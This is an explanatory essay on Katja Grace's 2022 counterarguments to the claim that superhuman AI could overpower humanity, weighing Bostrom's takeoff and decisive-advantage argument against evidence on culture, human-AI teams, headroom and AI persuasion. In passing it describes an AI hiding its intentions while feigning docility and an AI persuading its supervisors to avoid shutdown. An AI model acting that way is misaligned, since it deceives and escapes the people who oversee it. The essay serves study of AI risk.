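# Could superhuman AI overpower humanity? Katja Grace's 2022 counterarguments

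## What does Grace argue, and against which claim?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is an essay by the researcher Katja Grace about the argument that advanced artificial intelligence threatens human survival. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Grace lists gaps in the argument, which are either steps she knows no sufficient reason to accept or quantities that the conclusion depends on but nobody has measured. She does not try to show that AI is safe. More than half of the gaps concern one step, the claim that AI systems more capable than any human could take control of the future from humans.

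Grace co-founded AI Impacts and leads its research team, according to Pillay (2024) in *TIME*. The organization studies questions about the future of AI whose answers would affect decisions now, and it often approaches them indirectly. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*, a 2023 podcast interview, Grace gave the example of the cotton gin. If Eli Whitney's machine improved sharply on earlier gins, that is a little evidence about how often technologies advance in sharp jumps, and so about whether AI might. AI Impacts also surveys experts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023.

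Grace published the essay, dated 31 August 2022, on the AI Impacts blog on 14 October, with the subtitle "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk" (AI Impacts, 2022). Two of the weaknesses concern whether AI would have goals, four concern whether those goals would be bad, nine concern whether AI could overpower humanity, and one concerns the argument as a whole. Five days after the essay appeared there, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein posted a point-by-point rebuttal, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022).

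Grace listed arguments that came to mind, without doing a literature review, and acknowledges that other writers may already have filled some of the gaps. Grace planned to try the arguments out on readers before writing reference pages on both sides of the question. Those pages were still unfinished at the time of the interview, and it was only in 2024 that Grace and Nathan Young put a set of arguments for AI risk on the AI Impacts wiki.

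Grace accompanies nearly every gap with a short sketch of what the world might look like if the gap matters. To illustrate the doubt about whether AI would have dangerous goals, she imagines systems that trade stocks, direct traffic or try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast like a competent employee, but none of them builds nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their designers didn't give them that kind of behavior. The sketches are useful because they make abstract doubts concrete enough for readers to compare with events, including those of the four years up to late 2026.

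### The basic case

Grace reconstructs the argument for existential risk from conversations and reading, and calls the result the basic case. It has three steps.

The first step in the argument is that any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, meaning it pushes towards particular outcomes. Such systems are commercially useful because the owner can name an objective and let the system work out how to achieve it. Training may also produce goals that nobody intended, and a system with inconsistent goals may have reasons to make them more consistent.

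The next claim is that achieving these goals would probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody has a reliable way to specify good goals or to instill them in a machine. Part of the problem is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and power. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could in principle settle for red cubes, but they will still fight over the energy needed to make them.

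Step III is the one at issue here. If such systems exist in the numbers one should expect, they will be capable of taking control of the future from humans. Grace describes two routes, either of which would be enough:

- **Rapid destruction.** AI destroys humanity quickly, through extreme skill at designing technology or at strategic scheming. It might have that skill from the start or gain it in an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI keeps improving AI. The danger could come from exceptional heights of intelligence, or from highly destructive ideas that lie only slightly beyond human minds.
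- **Gradual accrual.** AI systems collect power and resources over time, because greater intelligence gets them more of both than humans get on average. No single moment of takeover need occur.

In a footnote, Grace defines superhuman AI as systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Few people would expect the most gifted strategist alive, made a bit more gifted, to overpower several billion others, so a defender of step III has to add a further claim about the world, which could turn out false. They might argue that there will be a vast number of such systems, that the systems will improve very fast once they pass the human level, that a catastrophic invention lies just beyond the reach of human minds, or that a modest advantage will compound until humans have little left.

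If "superhuman" were given a higher bar, such as "more capable than all of civilization combined", step III would be nearly true by definition. But anyone making the argument would then have to show that someone will build such a system, and how it would advance from human level to that point without giving people time to respond.

### The nine points of Section C

Section C of the essay attacks step III. Its points, in Grace's order, are these:

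1. Human power comes largely from knowledge and cooperation built up across whole societies, so an AI that outthinks any individual has not thereby matched humanity.
2. An AI agent, a system that pursues an objective by choosing its own steps, may have only a small edge over a person using tool AI, which does cognitive work on request and leaves the choice of aims and steps to that person.
3. People have reason to avoid handing work to AI agents whose values they cannot check, even where the agents perform as well as the alternatives.
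4. Nobody knows how much headroom, or room for improvement above human performance, exists in the tasks that would matter in a contest for control.
5. Intelligence is one source of power among many, and it may lose out to money, allies, trust and affordances, meaning what society lets someone do, such as own property, earn wages, vote or hold office.
6. Taking over the world is so expensive and difficult that for most goals it may be a poor plan.
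7. The outcome depends on how much cognitive labor AI systems supply, that is, the total amount of thinking they do, and on how much of it they direct at seizing power, yet the basic case contains no estimate of either.
8. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI may turn slowly, and small differences between brains may not produce the huge differences in ability that some people infer from comparing humans with apes.
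9. "Control", "power" and "alignment with human values" are vague terms, and the worry may dissolve once someone makes them precise.

Grace spends only one paragraph on the objection that the argument's terms are vague. For instance, control is not obviously zero-sum, since an AI system might gain some without humans losing the same amount. Grace says the argument could turn out like the "population bomb", a compelling abstract argument for disaster that did not fit reality well enough to come true. But Grace also guesses that someone could clarify the concepts without endangering the argument, so the objection is largely undeveloped.

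The section about ability includes a point about how difficult and risky a takeover would be, because that affects whether an AI would have reason to try. An agent that could seize the world without effort or risk would have some reason to do so for almost any goal, and that reason weakens as the attempt becomes harder or riskier.

### Bostrom's argument

Grace's basic case is an outline. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, argued in far more detail that AI could take control. Grace knew the book well, having posted summaries for a weekly online reading group on it in autumn 2014, including *Superintelligence 7* (2014), on the fifth chapter, and *Superintelligence 8* (2014), on the sixth.

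Bostrom starts from human dominance. Relatively minor changes in brain size and organization since humans' last common ancestor with the great apes led to abstract thought, complex communication and the accumulation of culture. The Oxford Martin School (2014), where Bostrom worked, introduced his book *Superintelligence* with the corollary that, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans could come to depend on a machine. Bostrom includes culture in this account as a product of better brains. In an earlier short piece, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops.

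The computer scientist Ernest Davis found this inference weak, in a review that Grace quoted to the reading group. Davis pointed out that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what follows if an elephant and a mouse are the better comparison.

The next step in the argument concerns the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as optimization power (the skilled effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If the AI supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*, then d*I*/d*t*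 = *I*/*k* and intelligence grows exponentially.

Bostrom's second illustration has faster growth. People supply a constant effort *c*, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's capability. Capability doubles every 18 months while the system contributes little to its own design. Once its own effort is included, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)·*I*. Bostrom calls the point where the system's contribution overtakes everyone else's the crossover. From there, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and the equation gives infinite capability at 18 months. Bostrom intends these as illustrations, because physical limits would intervene, and does not rule out a slow takeoff.

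Speed matters because a fast takeoff turns a short lead into a large gap. Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, from the atomic bomb to missiles with multiple warheads, and put the follower between one and 60 months behind. If takeoff takes a week, the leader finishes before a rival a few months behind has begun. A six-month lead can be enough even if takeoff takes a year. If two projects each need nine months to go from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, the one with a six-month head start finishes three months before the other gets to the crossover.

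Such a leader could have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. In Chapter 6, Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would make up this lead: improving intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. Grace noted for the reading group that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A system with some of the six could use them to get the others. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be docile, and acts openly once it no longer needs to hide.

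The last step is from having an advantage to ruling the world. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the global level, strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. It could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. Someone with the means to form a singleton might not do so. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks the considerations that restrain people might not restrain a machine. States dislike staking everything on a gamble, but an AI might be indifferent to risk. Human conspirators have to fear one another, but an AI acting as a single agent would have no fellow conspirators. A large enough technological lead would also make conquest easy.

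### Two different questions

Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence could outpace everyone else, including rival AI projects. He suggests comparing the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between the average human and a beetle or a worm. Grace asks about a much earlier moment, when AI systems have just passed the best human, and doubts that this alone determines who controls the future.

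An answer to one question does not carry over to the other. If takeoff lasts a few days, many of Grace's points are much weaker, because the modestly superhuman stage they describe ends before anybody can make use of it. If takeoff lasts decades, Bostrom's single winner becomes unlikely, but humans might still lose as power gradually accrues to many AI systems, none of which dominates the rest. Grace's doubt about how fast intelligence would grow therefore matters a great deal to both arguments.

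Some of Grace's later objections already appear in the 2014 notes. Grace wrote that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies, so the copies would not act as one side in a conflict. Grace also argued that keeping a breakthrough secret is not always the best way to profit from it, and gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who probably should not have kept it secret to try to seize power alone. Few people, Grace observed, expected one AI project to dictate the future, and they often disagreed with Bostrom about how fast AI would advance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissent to the same post, thought the jump in productivity that a single project would need was conceivable but unlikely.

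The 2022 essay provisionally concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern because enough of the uncertainties might resolve badly, but Grace could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace gave a rough estimate of a 19% chance of the world being destroyed, based partly on calculation and partly on guesswork. Grace added that the estimate had perhaps risen since, partly because of the pandemic, though that might just be visceral fear. Before the pandemic, Grace would have assumed that people facing a dangerous virus would all wear good masks by the second day, and estimates of AI risk that count on people acting sensibly may be wrong in the same way.

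## Does human power come from individual intelligence or from shared knowledge?

Many introductions to AI risk, like Bostrom's argument, start from the claim that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. Grace thinks instead that people are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations, and that any one person's cleverness adds very little.

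Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of what Bob has was produced by the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without a culture to draw on gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

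Bob also benefits from better coordination. The most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional gathering where several tribes trade. Bob's society has far more people, and they can organize through banks, instant messaging and the internet. Coordination may itself be a product of intelligence, but again, not of Bob's own intelligence.

Grace adds that even within one society, geniuses live much as average people do. Someone twice as smart as anyone else doesn't get to use technology that is twice as good, because one person contributes almost nothing to a society's technology. They can buy a larger share of the same technology everyone else buys.

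### From one mind to a society

If that is right, many people are wrong to imagine that an AI slightly smarter than a human would invent slightly better technology than humans have, because human technology is the work of societies. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence, worked on it. Grace finds it plausible that the project would have taken twice as many person-years without a few particular people, but the most likely candidates seem to her to have been running things more than doing science.

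So anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman system to outdo such a project alone is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. The system might do a large share of the work of one research project. Matching a society's results would take something on the scale of a society, such as a very large number of AI systems whose combined abilities exceed those of a large number of people.

The factor of a hundred thousand makes the argument look stronger than it is. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, so an AI would have had to replace the thinking of far fewer than 100,000 people. But it would still have needed the plants to make a bomb, however much thinking it could do.

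Grace notes an exception in a footnote about mathematics. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then human society as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one would surpass all of humanity at that task, despite being only a little better than the best mathematician. Whether a society outperforms its best member depends on whether success at the task depends on everyone's combined effort or on the single best attempt.

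Grace then makes a concession that greatly weakens the objection. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans both at extracting information from humanity's stockpile of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. In that case, AI may be even better placed to compete with humans than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. But she still thinks that reading the internet may not be enough, because people learn habits and customs by copying, and a factory contains the results of work that its owner may be unable to describe. People's ability to use knowledge also depends on their position and rights, which society might not extend to machines.

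The claim about coordination is the less certain half of the guess. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a 2026 blog post, disputes the idea that AI agents will become collectively intelligent just because human societies did. Groups can also be collectively stupid, and the blogger sees the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Agents that learned from human knowledge might reach the same limits as the humans who produced it. The post leaves the question open and recommends investigating it before relying on the analogy with human societies.

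### What made humans different

Grace cites *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard reference for the view that culture made humans powerful. She says she hasn't read it, and can't see how the claim could be false. However, researchers dispute how much of human power comes from culture, and some of their evidence is experimental.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations against each other. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, children too young for school should outdo apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. If humans instead have special skills for learning from one another, these children should do about as well as apes on physical problems but much better on social ones.

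The team gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care center and 105 German children aged two and a half. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days. The physical tasks, such as tracking a reward after it changed places or using a stick to reach one, covered space, quantity and cause. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had watched, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

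| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct trials | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, correct trials | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The cultural explanation predicts this result. But the experimenter was always human, so the apes had to read another species' gestures, although they had grown up in close contact with people. The children had also been talking for about a year. The tie on physical tasks also leaves out a relevant difference. The children beat both ape species at causal problems that required a judgment before acting, while the chimpanzees were better at using the stick.

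Evidence from adults is harder to dismiss. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. In the 1840s, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration, at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the main harbor's Inuit name means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had two years to work out how to feed themselves, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived both winters.

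Knowledge can disappear as well. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered that such things existed but could not make them, and their numbers fell until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools. Because the group's brains had not changed, Boyd and colleagues think such cases rule out superior intelligence as the sole explanation of human success. But these cases don't show that intelligence was unimportant in inventing the kayak.

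The best-known opposing view comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that humans succeed by using causal reasoning and cooperation to get past the defenses of other species. A plant needs many generations to evolve a new poison, but people can work out how to remove it within a lifetime. One of his examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. After digging several holes without finding the animal, one hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the vine ended and dig there. Pinker attributes some of the skill in that hunt to earlier generations and some to improvisation.

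The two views overlap. Pinker holds that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable, and Boyd and colleagues don't deny that people reason. They disagree about how much people can achieve by individual reasoning without inherited knowledge. Pinker's view is more worrying when applied to AI. If humans overpowered their prey by devising new methods faster than the prey could adapt, then an AI that devises methods faster than human institutions can respond would have a similar advantage, even if everyone started with the same knowledge.

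In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a participant in the 2014 reading group asked why Bostrom credited general intelligence for human culture. Improvements specific to storing and communicating information might have made culture possible, in which case human history would suggest that better transmission brings power. The participant granted that AI may well have better transmission too. Another commenter thought that transmission might be near diminishing returns and that AI needed better algorithms. Someone else pointed out that Paleolithic humans had already spread across the planet, while chimpanzees had not. Boyd and colleagues would answer that this spread also depended on culture, since tropical foragers could not have survived on the Eurasian steppe without tailored clothing and well-built shelters.

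Later work has not settled whether intelligence or shared culture came first. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reverses Bostrom's order by proposing that advanced human cognition evolved because it helped people pass culture on. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017), a short commentary, points to a paradox in the idea that culture made people generally smarter, since learning from others is often thought to reduce the need to work things out for yourself.

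The order in which humans developed intelligence and shared knowledge matters less for AI than for human history, because a system trained on human writing starts out with a great deal of that knowledge. Henrich's later review, *What makes us smart* (2023), describes how larger, more diverse and better-connected networks of minds innovate faster, and how inventions such as counting systems and fractions make each member a better thinker. If the same holds for networks of AI systems, the culture argument gives little reason to feel safe once many such systems work together well.

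### Do smarter parties win?

Grace separately argues that intelligence often loses out to other advantages. Elephants are much smarter than gnats, but they don't rule gnats or obviously have more control over the environment. Ernest Davis makes the same point against Bostrom by comparing an elephant with a mouse. A reply on *Superintelligence 8* was that some gaps in intelligence can bring power even if others don't. The supercomputers of 2014 might be to us as elephants are to mice, and their existence might suggest that the equivalent of humans will come soon. The elephant is also a poor model for AI because it shows how little intelligence achieves without accumulated knowledge, which AI systems have.

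Comparing people within a society avoids this difficulty, since they can all draw on much the same stock of knowledge. Grace writes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This matches a study by Jay Zagorsky of Ohio State University, in which each IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 of extra yearly income (*You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds*, Ohio State University, 2007). Multiplying by 30 points gives Grace's range. Zagorsky found no strong relationship between intelligence and total wealth, which is arguably closer to power than income is. CBS News reported that his data came from a 2004 survey of more than 7,000 Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Only about 2% of people score 130 or more, so a sample of that size would contain perhaps 150 of them, too few to learn much from about the extreme top.

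A newer study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), has better data on high earners. It used the test results of 59,000 Swedish military conscripts. Ability and wages rose together over most of the wage range. Above about €60,000 a year, average ability leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of about 115), and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

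Politics seems to follow the same pattern. Grace describes elected representatives as somewhat smarter than average, but not radically so. In the Swedish data, differences in prestige among members of parliament, judges, doctors, professors, lawyers and accountants were unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the Swedish result covers only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills. The result also shows the average ability of people at each income, not the average income of people at each level of ability. Brilliant people could earn far more than everyone else and still be a small minority among top earners, because there are so few of them.

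Grace uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it. This responds to a possible defense of the basic case, that humans are so alike that intelligence could be decisive without showing up in comparisons between them. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst. Under the Elo formula, a player who is 2,000 points behind can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Guesses on an online chess forum put the gap between random moves and amateur play at roughly 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but champion level only in 1997.

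But chess ratings measure a trained skill, and people may differ much less in general intelligence than in chess. You also can't infer from the range of human ability how far a machine can surpass the best human.

IQ studies count against any general rule that the smarter party ends up in charge. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because smart people resemble their neighbors in most other ways. Smart people think at roughly the same speed as others, need sleep, can't copy themselves, and don't act as a bloc. Grace observes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, but it is a social club whose members have no common goal. An AI system could differ from people in all these respects at once, and the studies of wages among Swedes and Americans include no example of that.

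### Mathematics in 2026

AI results since the essay appeared bear on its claim about societies and single minds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that, in the equations of fluid motion, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speeds, and a computer checked the proof.

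This fits Grace's expectation quite well. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work if an agent-hour counts as a person-hour. That is more like a large research community working for four days than one clever machine outdoing a field. It also supports the concession that AI may coordinate well, and counts against the fear that big groups of agents would mostly get in each other's way, at least on a task like this one. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents also depended on existing human ideas, which would support the culture argument further.

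The results OpenAI released a month later fit less well. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these open problems.

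Prompting a model once is much more like asking a colleague than organizing a Manhattan Project. Grace expected a somewhat superhuman intelligence to contribute noticeably to a particular research endeavor, not to make humans obsolete across many by itself. One model made progress on hundreds of problems, which contradicts the spirit of that expectation, even though it left most of the 4,000 unsolved. The model didn't need the division of labor and pooling of discoveries that, on the culture argument, make a society more capable than a crowd, even if you count its thousands of separate attempts as thousands of workers.

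The footnote about level 10 problems anticipated this better than the main text did. Progress in mathematics often depends on the best single attempt. The field is unusually favorable for AI in other ways too, because most of what mathematicians know is written down and a computer can check a formal proof without any experiment. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, makes a similar point about Go. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days because it could generate unlimited practice games by playing itself, whereas most knowledge about the world comes from slow trial and error. An AI trying to build a new weapon would have to learn in that slower way, and would need something like the Manhattan Project's industrial plants.

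Grace's claim that society-scale results need a society-scale effort therefore still holds for work of that kind, but someone can now assemble the thinking part of that effort more quickly. The Manhattan Project had to recruit, house and feed its people, and train many of them, before they could contribute. OpenAI's 10,000 agents needed computers and electricity, and finished in less than a week.

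## Would AI agents far outperform people who have AI tools?

Even if AI systems have no trouble with shared knowledge, their advantage over people could still be modest, since people will have AI tools too and some tasks leave little room for improvement. Grace also doubts that AI systems could easily turn a modest advantage into power, because employers can't verify the systems' goals and the money the systems earn goes to their owners.

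### People with tools

Grace writes that "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. The right comparison for an agent is therefore a person with the best current AI tools. Grace doesn't claim that the person would win, but she argues that people would lose control more slowly if the gap were narrower, which would give measures such as subsidies for human work a better chance of preventing that loss.

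Grace sees three possible advantages for agents. First, training a sufficiently capable system may always produce an agent, leaving no equivalent tool. Second, an agent can fit every step to the final goal, while a tool that handles one part of a job can't. Third, using a tool is clumsier than using your own mind. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator. But Grace thinks this matters mainly for small, quick tasks, since anyone making a large financial decision will get the calculator. In her sketch of the future, agents excel in fast-moving situations, while tool AI does most of the advanced science. The part about science looks doubtful now that 10,000 agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

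One reader answered Grace with the history of chess. Two decades after a computer first beat the world champion, a human partner no longer gave a strong program any advantage. Chess suits computers unusually well, though, so experiments on more ordinary work are better evidence.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64. But they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Where people were the stronger party, combining the two gained 0.46 over the person alone. Where AI was stronger, adding a person lost 0.54. Two tasks from a study with the same design throughout show the pattern:

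| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers generative AI and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself, and in those the combination trailed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the overall pattern matches their earlier,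 manual analysis.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a person could correct a stronger AI, using questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and spotting deception. A small 2025 model, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9% right alone. Passing questions to people when the model seemed unsure raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's stated confidence was little help in identifying those questions. The participants were recruited online, so specialists might have helped more.

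Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings. Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, they argue that people and AI would do better together if people had more chance to learn.

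These studies make it doubtful that people will keep adding much to AI that is better than they are. They are weaker evidence against Grace's claim, which is about the size of the gap, because a team that trails the AI by a third of a standard deviation is not far behind. However, most such experiments involve short tasks with a person making the final decision, so they provide little evidence about a long project in which thousands of agents work faster than anyone can check. An employer also has little reason to keep paying someone who makes the results slightly worse. In her Hear This Idea interview, Grace granted that a person with tools would probably be less effective than an agent with the same abilities built in. She thought the outcome would depend on how much computing power went to each, and that some of the tools might help control agents.

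### Headroom

Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, however intelligent they are. Grace describes three kinds of task with little headroom:

- People already come close to the best possible performance, as with tic-tac-toe or solving a Rubik's cube reliably.
- People already get most of the value. Forks may be 95% as good as they can be, so a brilliant designer of forks would achieve very little.
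- Further improvement quickly becomes intractable, either because the computation grows too large or because the system is chaotic. Grace's example is the weather, which she thinks AI probably can't predict much further ahead than people can.

Grace expects much room to improve on human performance in tasks where thinking time limits how fast valuable work gets done, where the best performance theoretically possible is far above anything yet seen, or where people use inefficient methods. For example, people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would outdo them at arithmetic. Grace also notices that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, which is probably not the best method.

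Competitive tasks are harder to classify because AI might beat people in any contest that rewards the better side, but if both sides have AI, neither may gain anything. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defense attorneys, with verdicts staying much the same. Overall, she guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance, though she doesn't find this obvious.

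Jenner and Treutlein replied that the argument for existential risk needs only some valuable tasks to have room for improvement, which gives companies a reason to build stronger systems. Examples like tic-tac-toe and forks therefore don't undermine it. The argument also requires that AI would be better at taking over the world than people would be at stopping it. They thought both claims were clear and didn't argue for them at length.

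Grace's own categories give some support to the worry about AI agents, since a struggle for control is a competition, and a small edge can decide a competition. A commenter on her essay pointed out that slightly better military tactics might be enough to defeat a country. But the defenders would also have AI. If they can rely on it, the attacker would be competing against people with tools, and its advantage over them could be much smaller than its advantage over people alone.

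The best-known current version of the headroom argument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations need time to change how they work. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where computers can far outperform people. In many other tasks, in their view, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near that limit. They take a bolder and more testable position than Grace's, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

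### Persuasion, weather and medicine

Grace's sketch of a world with little headroom includes a guess that AI could manipulate people only a little better than people already do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI.

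The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. So AI had room to outperform people, as Grace expects in tasks where thinking speed is the limit.

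Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, however, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Getting people to listen is also difficult. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers think that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the danger to democracies, because people can close a chatbot that argues with them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli accepts that AI is superhuman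 at persuasion in studies but finds no evidence of this outside them.

Grace's guess was wrong about conversations, but may still be right about mass opinion. A takeover might depend more on conversations, because an AI system that wanted to avoid being shut down would need to convince the few people who supervise it, and it may talk with them every day. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still open, because it concerns people acting against their own interests. The most costly action in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was giving some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7, but people often give to charity anyway.

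Grace's guess about the weather has held up better. Meteorologists have long thought that the weather on a particular day can't be predicted more than about two weeks ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until they swamp the forecast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim seemed to break this limit. They adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the method requires data on the weather being predicted, so it can't produce a real forecast. At most, it shows that there are starting data that would let the model predict that far ahead.

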